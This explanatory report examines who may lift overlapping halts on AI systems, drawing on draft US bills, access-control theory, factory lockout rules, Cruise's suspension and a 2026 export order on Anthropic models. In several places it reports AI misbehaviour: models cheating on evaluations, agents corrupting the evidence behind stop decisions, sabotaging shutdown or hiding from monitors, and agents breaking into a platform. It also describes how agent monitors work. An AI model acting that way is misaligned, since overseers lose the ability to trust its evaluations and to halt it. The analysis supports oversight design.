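# Release rules when several authorities can each impose a halt on an AI system

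## Halts, releases and what the law says about them

A halt is an order or command that stops an AI system, or restricts what it may do, until somebody lifts the order. The authorities that can impose halts include regulators, courts, government departments, committees inside the company that runs the system, and supervisors whom the company designated beforehand. A release lifts a halt or reduces it to something milder. When several authorities have power over the same system, their halts can overlap, so a release rule sets the condition that the authorities must meet before anyone may lift or reduce the restriction.

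People have written a lot about who may stop an AI system but little about who may restart it. Most of the theory on release therefore comes from older fields, mainly voting theory, access control in computer security, distributed computing and industrial safety. Whether each idea applies to AI is a separate question.

### Why restarting takes more than stopping

A designer can give the power to impose a halt and the power to lift it to different people. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case of a stop. Anyone present may press it, without permission or expertise, but only staff may restart the escalator.

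AI companies also lean toward stopping an agent when in doubt. OpenAI changed its response procedure after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when an AI monitor flags an agent, staff must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

An example with invented figures helps explain the lean toward halting. Suppose a dangerous system left running does 100 times as much harm per day as a safe system kept off. Halting then does less expected harm whenever the odds of danger exceed 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. Say the system starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and an alarm sounds that goes off for 90% of dangerous systems and 2% of safe ones. The alarm is 45 times likelier if the system is dangerous, so the probability of danger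 rises to about 4.3%, and one alarm from one authority is enough to justify the halt. The threshold for restarting is the same 1%, but getting back below it after the alarm requires evidence about 4.5 times likelier to come from a safe system than from a dangerous one. Weeks of running without incident might provide that evidence, but the system cannot build up that record while it is halted.

Tests can supply evidence for a release, but an AI system, unlike a brake, may be able to cheat on them. Perez, who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University, stresses that a capable AI agent can corrupt the evidence on which a decision to stop depends, and cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations. This seems to be a bigger problem for releases than for halts, because a release depends largely on how the system behaves while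 people are examining it, whereas a halt can be based on an incident that people saw happen.

These are all reasons to require better evidence at release. The argument for also requiring more authorities to agree is that they know different things. An agency that is satisfied about a model's hacking skills may have no view on the fault in its medical advice that worried another authority. But each extra approval required makes it more likely that a safe system stays off. An authority that cannot lift its own halt without the consent of others may also hesitate to impose it, so a strict release rule can delay halts. Shutting a system down is also not always safe. Perez points to process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the accident operators wanted to prevent. A model that runs part of a power grid could present the same difficulty.

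Distributed computing, the study of programs that run across many machines, names two properties that a release rule should have. Safety means that something bad, here the restart of a dangerous system, never happens. Liveness means that something good, here the restart of a safe system, eventually happens. Either is easy to achieve alone. A rule that forbids every release is perfectly safe but never lets a safe system run again, while ending every halt after an hour provides liveness with very little safety. Liveness also sets no deadline, so a release after ten years strictly satisfies it but is useless to the company and its customers.

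An engineer can sometimes prove that a program has both properties, because the bad state is something the program itself can check. No authority can check directly whether a model is dangerous. It has evidence, and it will make mistakes of two kinds. In a wrongful release, the authorities restart a system that is still dangerous. In a wrongful retention, they keep a safe one halted. Deadlock is a different sort of failure, in which nobody can meet the release condition whatever the facts about the system's safety. A rule that requires the consent of an agency which the government has since abolished is in deadlock, even if every living expert agrees that the model is harmless. (Designers have remedies, expiry dates among them.)

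### Three authorities and one model

Suppose that authorities A, B and C supervise one model. They might be three national regulators, or a regulator, a court and a company's own safety committee. Each can demand a restriction level, a step on a scale that runs from normal operation to fully off:

| Level | What the model may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | No tool use: it can answer, but cannot run code, browse or operate other software |
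| 2 | No tool use, and vetted users only |
| 3 | Off |

Each level keeps the restrictions of the one before it. A demands level 3, B demands level 2, and C demands level 0, meaning C has imposed no halt. The restriction in force is the level that applies to the model once all standing halts are combined. If the strictest demand prevails, that is level 3, and the model is off.

Four release rules will come up repeatedly. Under separate release, each authority lifts only its own halt, and the system stays restricted while any halt stands. Under unanimous release every listed authority must agree, including those that imposed no halt. Under majority release a set number *k* of the *n* authorities suffices, even over the objection of one that imposed a halt. Under sequential release the authorities approve in a fixed order, each acting only after the one before. In the example they come out like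 this, with *k* = 2 for the majority rule:

| Release rule | To go from off to level 2 | To return to normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | A lowers its own halt to 2 | A and B both lift their halts |
| Unanimous | A, B and C all agree | A, B and C all agree |
| Majority, 2 of 3 | Any two agree; B and C can do it against A | Any two agree; A and C can do it against B |
| Sequential, in the order A, B, C | A approves, then B, then C | A approves, then B, then C |

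C never asked for a restriction, and its position changes most from row to row. Under separate release, it has no part in the decision. Under unanimous release, it can keep the model off after A and B are both satisfied. Under majority release, A and B each need C's support to overrule the other. A, by contrast, saw enough danger to demand a full stop, but under majority release B and C can undo that stop the next day.

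### Forty instruments, seven binding

Existing AI law offers a designer little help in choosing among these rules. Perez surveyed a defined set of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including national laws, international agreements and private documents such as AI developers' safety frameworks. Perez examined what it is technically possible to interrupt, who may interrupt it and against whose objection, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Only seven of the forty contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how authorities should coordinate an interruption, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

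The European Union has gone further than most jurisdictions. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that halts them in a safe state, and requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to suspect certain risks. Perez reads the Act as leaving open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and under what conditions the system may restart. A Korean statute provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only at an agency's request. In the United States, Perez found no AI-specific instrument that confers a power to halt a running system. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI states that it does not authorize mandatory clearance before release, and the state laws cover reporting, assessment and disclosure.

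The survey covers only the texts of the instruments, so it does not show what officials do when a case arises. A different selection of forty instruments would also change the count of seven. On resumption, the survey finds that "none is complete", but an instrument could contain a partial clause on restarting and still be incomplete. Perez elsewhere writes that current provisions neglect structured reopening "almost entirely", which leaves room for exceptions. The survey therefore does not support the claim that no AI instrument anywhere has a release condition.

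The survey also covers only AI instruments, but authorities can halt AI systems under other law. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It then lifted them without publishing any standard for what had satisfied it, as Maldonado complains in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. Having little AI law therefore does not mean having weak powers to halt AI systems. Officials may instead exercise those powers without a written release rule, which is arguably worse for everyone who has to plan around them.

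Even Perez's framework focuses more on halting a system than on releasing it. Its four questions are all about interrupting a system and contesting the interruption. Conditions for reopening have no separate heading and appear only as one of several things the law must fit to the technology.

A separate part of the same work examines practice and uses a different method from the survey. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems. If these figures are roughly right, most harmful systems are never halted, so release rules don't matter for them, though the exceptions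 probably include the largest and most contested cases.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most direct attempt so far to write a halting power into American law is a House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In the text Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let only the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent.

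The power would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing, at market prices, to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would become available once the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment by the system from its monitors, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

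The order must be proportionate to the incident. It could require the company to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company would do this itself because, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would at least keep a restart physically possible.

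The bill is much less clear about who could lift the order. It has no clause on lifting an order, no expiry date and no test for the model to pass. The company may petition the Secretary for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in effect in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition counts as refused if there is no decision by then. The company may also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, if it files within 60 days. An official who can issue an order can ordinarily withdraw it, so the Secretary could presumably end the halt at any time, but the bill creates no duty to consider doing so.

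Suppose a company finds the fault and repairs it on day 20. Its deadline to petition passed on day 2. It can still go to court, but courts reviewing an agency's order usually look at whether the order was justified when the agency made it, and the company is arguing that things have changed since. Its only other option is to ask the Secretary informally. Neither of the bill's formal routes suits a company that accepts the halt and has repaired the fault, because both are suited to companies that think the halt was a mistake from the start.

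The provisions on milder measures are lopsided in the same way. When writing rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated framework that includes slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities and moving dependent services to an earlier version. These steps are much like levels 0 to 3, but there is no account of how a system returns to a lower level.

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. On 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

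### Bills that do set an end

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to a release condition. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders, which the Secretary could renew, would generally last up to 90 days, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

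If that summary is accurate, a halt under the Kill Switch Act continues when the Secretary of Homeland Security does nothing, while a halt under the FRONTIER Act ends when the Secretary of Commerce does nothing. Expiry gives the FRONTIER Act some liveness that the Kill Switch Act lacks, but it doesn't depend on whether the model is safe, so a dangerous system could return because an official missed a date. The Secretary can prevent this by renewing the halt, but repeated renewals can also keep a safe model off. The standard for the finding would not restrain the Secretary much, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which gives little help in deciding when a risk is no longer impending.

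If Congress passed both bills, two Secretaries could halt the same model on different grounds and for different lengths of time. The Kill Switch Act has no rule for that overlap and includes Commerce only as a department to consult.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This release condition depends on the government's readiness rather than on any particular model, so a developer could do nothing to meet it. If lawmakers could not agree on the agency, the pause would continue, which is close to deadlock.

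Two Senate efforts are less detailed on release. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models and leave its use to the companies, making the developer the halting authority. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the attempt by objecting (Anews, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

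By early December 2026, none of these bills had become law. Democrats take over Congress in January and want to legislate on AI, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a difficult fight and a president who has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

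## How overlapping halts combine into the restriction in force

If Congress let two Secretaries halt the same model, the company running it could receive one order to switch the model off and another to cut off only some of its users. The company would have to combine those orders into a single setting, and the result depends on how it stores them. It can keep one shared switch that every authority may set, or it can keep a separate record of what each authority demands and work out the setting from those records.

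### One switch or several records

With a shared switch, the most recent command takes effect, so anyone who can set the switch can undo anyone else's halt, even by accident. Suppose that, of the three authorities in the example, B acts first and orders level 2 (no tool use, vetted users only). A then sees something worse and orders level 3 (system off). A week later B renews its order, meaning only to keep its own restriction, but this returns the switch to level 2 and lifts A's halt.

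| Event | Shared switch | Separate records (A, B, C) | In force under separate records |
|---|---|---|---|
| B demands level 2 | 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |
| A demands level 3 | 3 | 3, 2, 0 | 3 |
| B renews its demand for level 2 | 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 3 |
| A lowers its demand to level 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 2 |
| B lifts its halt | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

With the shared switch, B's renewal turns the model back on against A's order. By the last row, the model is operating normally, although A still wants the model's tools off.

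A shared switch is simple to read, and it cannot leave a forgotten halt in force after the agency that imposed it is gone. It works well enough when one authority clearly outranks the rest. It is hard to defend among equals, because any authority that disagrees with a halt can lift it.

Patching the switch doesn't help much. If it refuses every command that would lower it, nobody can ever release the system. If it lets whoever set the current level lower it again, A can withdraw its level 3, but the switch no longer holds any trace of B's level 2 and has no way to stop there. A counter of standing halts, with a restart at zero, has a different hole: B could withdraw twice and cancel A's halt along with its own. The company has to store who made each demand and what level they demanded. (The records should also be hard to forge, which digital signatures can take care of.)

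### The highest-demand rule

When each authority's demand is recorded separately, the restriction in force is the highest level that any authority demands. An authority can therefore lower the restriction only if its own demand is the sole highest, and only as far as the highest demand among the others.

If one authority demands restriction level *d*, and the highest level that any other authority demands is *M*, then the restriction in force is the larger of the two, max(*d*, *M*). The first authority can change *d* but not *M*.

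Suppose first that *d* is no higher than *M*, so the restriction in force is *M*. If the authority switches to a new demand *d′*, the restriction becomes max(*d′*, *M*), which is at least *M*. So the authority cannot lower the restriction.

Now suppose that *d* is higher than *M*, so that nobody else demands as much and the restriction in force is *d*. If the authority cuts its demand to *d′*, the restriction becomes max(*d′*, *M*). This is lower than *d* because both *d′* and *M* are, but it cannot fall below *M*.

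In the running example, the demands are (3, 2, 0), with A demanding level 3 and B level 2. If A drops to level 1, the restriction falls to max(1, 2) = 2, the same result as if A lifted its halt altogether. B cannot lower the restriction while A demands level 3. If B lifts its halt anyway, the restriction stays at level 3 for the time being, but the lowest level A can reach alone falls from 2 to 0, so A alone can later return the model to normal operation. If A and B had both demanded level 3, neither could have lowered the restriction alone.

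Raising the restriction is much easier than lowering it, because any authority can raise it to any level without asking anyone. This suits a system in which halting requires less evidence than restarting. The order in which commands from different authorities arrive does not matter, because only each authority's latest demand counts.

The result assumes that the other authorities leave their halts unchanged. Suppose A and B both demand level 3, and each lifts its halt, trusting the other to keep the model off. If they act on the same afternoon, the model goes straight to normal operation, which neither of them wanted. Requiring notice before a withdrawal takes effect would deal with this.

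The proof also assumes that no one but the authority itself can change its record, and that the company obeys the resulting restriction. It doesn't show that the restriction is at the right level. One badly informed authority can keep a safe model off for as long as it likes, and majority release exists largely to let the others overrule such an authority.

### Restrictions that nobody can rank

In practice, halt orders often can't be ranked by strictness. Suppose authority A disables web access and code execution, while authority B disables code execution and answers about biology. Neither order is stricter than the other. The natural way to combine them is to take the union, so that a function stays off as long as at least one authority has disabled it. Here all three functions are off. If A lifts its halt first, only web access comes back, because B's order still covers the other two.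 If B lifts its halt first, only the biology answers come back. Code execution comes back only after both authorities have lifted their halts.

The same proof applies to each function separately if we treat each function as a scale with two levels, on and off. An authority can then restore a function only if no other authority has disabled it. The four levels in the example are a special case in which each level disables everything the level below it disables. The sets of disabled functions are therefore nested, so their union is the largest set, which is the one the highest demand imposes.

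When restrictions come in degrees, a designer can use several scales and apply the strictest value on each. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for security labels on files. In one of its policies, a label has a confidentiality level, from public to secret, and an integrity level, either trusted or untrusted. When two labels combine, the result takes the stricter value of each. This structure is called a product lattice. A lattice is an ordering in which some pairs may be unranked, but any two elements have a least element at or above both and a greatest element at or below both.

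When authorities restrict a system on separate scales, the combined restriction can be stricter than any of them asked for, which doesn't happen on a single scale. Say A forbids tool use but allows all users, and B allows tool use but only for vetted users. Together, their orders forbid tool use and allow only vetted users. If one authority limits a model to hospitals and another limits it to university laboratories, perhaps only a few teaching hospitals can still use it. The model is then nearly shut down, though nobody ordered that or checked whether it was safe. It seems sensible to show each authority the combined result before its order takes effect.

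The union also depends on the functions being separate. Suppose A forbids web access, B forbids code execution, and B then lifts its halt. The model may now be able to reach the web by running a program that fetches pages, even though A's halt is still in force. Sistla and colleagues designed Tether, a monitor for AI agents that type commands into a computer, to address this sort of problem. A command's text may not show that the Python script it runs contacts the network. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back outgoing network requests, and watches what the command does. It lets the effects through only if the policy permits all of them.

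### Orders that contradict each other

Sometimes orders cannot be combined because obeying one would violate another. A privacy regulator might order a company to delete a model's logs because they contain users' conversations, while a court orders the company to keep them as evidence.

Taking the union of all the halts works for prohibitions because switching everything off satisfies them all. Switching the model off does not fulfil an order to delete something, because that order requires action. Orders can also conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a model's weights, which another authority might want destroyed. An energy regulator could order a model to keep running because part of the grid depends on it, while a security agency orders it off.

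If a court orders a company to keep its logs and a privacy regulator orders it to delete them, the two authorities have to agree or somebody with power over both has to settle the conflict. Until then, the company should probably take the action it can still reverse, which is keeping the logs, because it can't recover them once they are deleted. Sealing the logs so that only the court can read them might give the privacy regulator most of what it wants, although the company would still be disobeying the deletion order. A release rule for AI systems should therefore list duties to act separately from prohibitions and name who decides when they conflict.

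### Deny-overrides, and what Tether proves

Engineers who control access to computer files have had this problem for decades, because one user may fall under several rules, some allowing an action and others denying it. XACML, a standard language for writing access policies, offers several ways to combine the results. Under deny-overrides, a single denial overrides any number of permissions. This is the highest-demand rule applied to a scale with two levels, allow and deny. XACML also offers permit-overrides, where one permission is enough, and first-applicable, where the first rule that applies determines the result.

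Tether uses deny-overrides for the rules inside a policy, so it denies an action if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it allows the action if at least one matching rule allows it, and applies a default if no rule matches. A policy that *requires* another allows an action only if the other allows it too. A policy can also *grant* what another policy allows, but the grant only loosens the default for actions that no local rule covers. It cannot override a rule that denies the action or a required policy.

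Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of this scheme in Lean, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs:

- Adding permissive rules to a policy never overturns a denial by one of its existing rules.
- If a required policy denies an action, the whole policy denies it, whatever else it contains.
- The order in which someone lists the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the recorded security state unchanged.

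The first two are closely related to the result about *d* and *M*. C's lack of objection cannot cancel A's halt, and if every authority's policy is required, each policy limits what the model may do.

None of the four properties covers a release, however. The first is about adding rules, and a release removes one. After a denial is removed, Tether evaluates the new policy as though the old rule had never existed. Under its threat model, an attacker cannot alter the policy, which is a reasonable assumption for defending against a rogue agent. But the model does not specify which of several legitimate authorities may edit the policy, as a release rule must.

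The proofs also concern abstract actions such as "copy" or "upload". They apply to a real machine only if Tether correctly translates each command's effects into those actions, and if the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy all work as intended. Sistla and colleagues tested that translation with randomly generated file operations and then ran Tether on two sets of coding tasks. Where it could trace every action, it blocked all the attacks, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. These figures exclude some attacks, such as those that break no rule about data flow, so they don't measure how well a halt would hold against every kind of misbehaviour.

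### The only-tighten rule and the intersection of authority

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), short for Know Your Agents, describes a governance layer for AI agents with a rule that fits some halts well. KYA serves many customer organisations, or tenants, on one platform. The platform sets default weights for scoring an agent's risk and default rules on which users may call which tools. A tenant may make either stricter but never looser. An agent can act only if it passes three layers of checks, on the caller's identity and roles, the governance policy for the action, and the roles the tool requires. Quadri writes this as an intersection of permissions, which is equivalent to a union of prohibitions.

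Quadri presents the only-tighten rule as an application of refinement calculus, a theory about replacing a specification with one at least as demanding, and offers a lemma for the rule's soundness. The security of the whole system depends on stronger assumptions, namely a trusted operator who holds the key that protects the evidence log and a trusted vendor who holds the key that signs policy updates. That may be a lot to assume among rival authorities, particularly if the operator is the company under the halt.

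KYA's structure also differs from that of three equal regulators because its platform sits above its tenants. If the platform default were level 2 on the example's scale, a tenant could demand level 3 but not level 1, and only the platform could change the default. Under separate records, no authority ranks above the others, and each authority's demand acts as a floor for the rest. A designer borrowing the rule should also be careful about which orders it compares, because if every new order from A had to be at least as strict as A's previous one, A could never lift its own halt.

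*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies a similar intersection to chains of agents. It specifies an agent's State, Action space, Reward and Constraints, with each constraint declared with its source, the place where software checks it and the response to a breach. Authority intersection is meant to prevent agents from gaining powers when they pass work to one another. It is an all-of rule, so an agent that acts for several parties may do only what all of them permit. Under an any-of rule, one party's permission would be enough, and an agent could gain powers by working for more parties.

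If every authority must permit operation, any one of them can halt the system, but if one authority's permission is enough, a halt requires all of them to withhold it. The rule "any authority may act" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the act is a halt or a release.

Besanson also argues that a finite penalty is generally no substitute for a hard constraint. If an agent loses 100 points for ignoring a halt but gains 150 from the forbidden action, it ends up 50 points ahead by ignoring the halt. The same argument counts against combining halts by adding penalties or averaging demands. The average of (3, 2, 0) is about 1.7, so C, which has no concern about the model, would weaken A's full stop just by being included.

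The evidence for SARC comes from a simulated purchasing task that Besanson ran with 50 random seeds. The system never violated a hard constraint when its checks captured those constraints exactly. When Besanson added errors to the checks and made enforcement fail some of the time, the remaining violations increased with those errors. Besanson says that SARC does not certify safety or legal compliance, and that a harmful action will get through if a check misses it. The experiment supports putting halts into software as firm limits, but it did not test how real regulators' orders would combine.

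### Group lockout

American factories have long used padlocks as separate records. Before repairing a machine, workers cut off its power and lock the switch or valve in the off position so that nobody can start the machine while they are inside it. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, sets the standard for this in 29 CFR 1910.147. When a group works on one machine, paragraph (f)(3) requires each worker to put a personal lock on a shared lockbox or similar device when starting work and remove it when stopping. Each lock must identify its owner and be strong enough that forcing it off takes something like bolt cutters. The person who applied a lock must be the one to remove it, with a narrow exception for absent workers.

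In answer to a letter about three workers replacing a pump, OSHA (2021) said that an arrangement much like a shared switch does not comply. In this first scenario, an operations employee locked out the energy sources and put the keys in a lockbox, and the supervisor put one lock on the box. The three workers used no locks of their own. Instead, the supervisor kept a written log of their names and made sure all three were clear before removing the lock.

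In the second scenario, the supervisor also locked the operations box, but then put the key to that lock in a second box at the pump. Each worker put a personal lock on the second box, so the supervisor could not get the key back until all three workers had removed their locks. OSHA accepted this arrangement.

If one person logs three workers' locks and also controls the power, that person can misread or forget the log and restore the power too early. When each worker puts their own lock on the switch, a supervisor's mistake cannot remove anyone else's lock. A company that lists every authority's halt in a spreadsheet but lets one manager restart the model is using the first arrangement.

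Removing the last lock doesn't start the pump, either. The standard requires an inspection of the work area and a check that everyone is clear, and the employer must tell affected workers that the locks are off before anyone starts the machine. An AI company could likewise treat the last release as permission to restart once it has finished its own checks.

Lifting a halt on an AI system differs from removing a worker's lock from a machine in two ways. A worker removes the lock after finishing the job and getting clear of the machine, and knows with near certainty that both have happened. An authority that lifts a halt is judging a model that may behave differently next month. Workers also have a reason to remove their locks, because they want to go home. A regulator may be blamed more for wrongly lifting a halt than for wrongly keeping it, and so may leave it in place for a long time.

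### Cruise's robotaxis in California

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how separate halts combine when two agencies regulate the same vehicles. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy autonomous vehicles. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may use them to carry passengers. The CPUC described the DMV's permit as a prerequisite for its own when it announced Cruise's first driverless passenger permit in *CPUC Approves First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Service Under Pilot Program*.

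In August 2023, the Commission voted to let Cruise charge for rides in San Francisco at all hours, and a week later the DMV told the company to halve its fleet of 300 vehicles while the agency investigated several incidents, according to CalMatters (2023). The DMV's restriction applied despite the Commission's approval.

The larger halt followed an accident on 2 October. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) records that the car stopped and then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. According to the order, Cruise met officials the next day, showed them video that ended at the first stop, and did not tell them about the later movement. Cruise disputed this and told CalMatters that it had shown the full video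 several times.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, as the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) makes clear. The Commission's suspension went further in one respect, because it also stopped Cruise from carrying passengers when a safety driver was present. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, an undated list, marks three Cruise permits as suspended: one for passenger service with a driver and two for driverless service. Together the two agencies' halts worked out like this:

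| Activity | DMV | Public Utilities Commission | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver, no passengers | Allowed | No bar | Allowed |
| Driverless testing, no passengers | Barred | No bar | Barred |
| Carrying passengers with a safety driver | Commercial service barred | Barred | Barred |
| Driverless passenger service | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The restriction in force covered every function that either halt disabled. If only the DMV had lifted its halt, driverless testing could have resumed, but passenger service would have stayed off while the Commission's suspension stood. If only the Commission had lifted its suspension, Cruise still could not have run a commercial service.

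Cruise had to stop commercial operations until it showed the DMV that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension." The suspension had no set length. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for reinstatement and would approve the application only once it was satisfied. The department enclosed two forms with the order. A company that thought the suspension was a mistake could use one to request a hearing, with a five-day deadline for the deployment permit, and a company that had repaired the fault could use the other to request reinstatement. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent of the reinstatement form.

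The Commission's position is less clear. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), issued on 1 December, ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties for withholding information. It sets no condition for getting the passenger permits back. According to a footnote, the DMV's suspension had itself caused the suspension of Cruise's authority to offer driverless rides. But in October, a Commission spokesperson had told CalMatters that the two agencies made their decisions separately.

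Both accounts could be partly right. The driverless authority may have lapsed automatically with the DMV permit, while the Commission separately decided to stop rides with a safety driver, which the footnote does not mention. If the Commission made its own decision, both agencies had to lift their suspensions before Cruise could carry passengers again. If the Commission's suspension followed automatically from the DMV's, lifting the DMV's might have ended both. The footnote adds that an end to the DMV's suspension would not prevent the Commission from suspending or revoking Cruise's permit on its own. This suggests that the Commission expected its linked suspension to end with the DMV's unless it acted, but the ruling doesn't settle the point.

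In June 2024 Cruise settled the Commission's case about withheld information, agreeing to pay $112,500 ($7,500 for each of 15 days) and to send collision reports to the Commission and the federal road safety regulator (Claims Journal, 2024). California law lets the Commission levy such daily fines instead of suspending a permit, so it was not clear that paying would help Cruise regain a permit. Authorities that link their halts could avoid this confusion by stating in the original order whether the second halt ends with the first or needs its own release.

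## Whether one country can lower the restriction for others

The two agencies that halted Cruise were both in California and had power over the same cars. Authorities in different countries don't share a legal system, so it is less obvious what it means for one of them to release a model. It could mean cancelling another country's order, which is rarely possible because a regulator in London has no power over an order signed in Washington. It could also mean lifting a domestic order so that the model runs at home again, which works only if no other country's order also reaches the model there. A country's decision can also change what runs abroad, without any decision by authorities there, when the company cannot divide its service by place or user. This effect, called spillover, can come from a halt or a release.

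A single American order in June 2026 raised all of these issues at once.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5, for the general public, ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, such as those for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations use the model to defend their own software. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

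Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, even those who worked for Anthropic, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

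The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) apologised for the disruption and called the order a misunderstanding. Perez cites an Axios headline reporting that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

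Sorting users would have required much more than a question at login. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that customers may have built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. An American firm's software might send a request on behalf of a Canadian employee, or with no person involved.

Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality that afternoon, and so could not keep the model on for them alone. The letter barred British users directly, so they would have lost access either way, as would all other non-Americans.

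The spillover may also have been deliberate. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* says the original intention was reportedly to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them. Export law gives the Commerce Department power over foreigners' access but not over a domestic product, so an order that Anthropic could not apply to foreigners alone would have been a way to halt the models for everyone. Such intent would be hard to prove, but it fits the short deadline.

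### From a list of names to a full release

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to revise the list "at any time" and the terms if circumstances changed.

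The third step came on 30 June, when Lutnick posted that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

| Period in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
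| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Listed US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | General public, worldwide | Listed US organisations, with more partners to follow |

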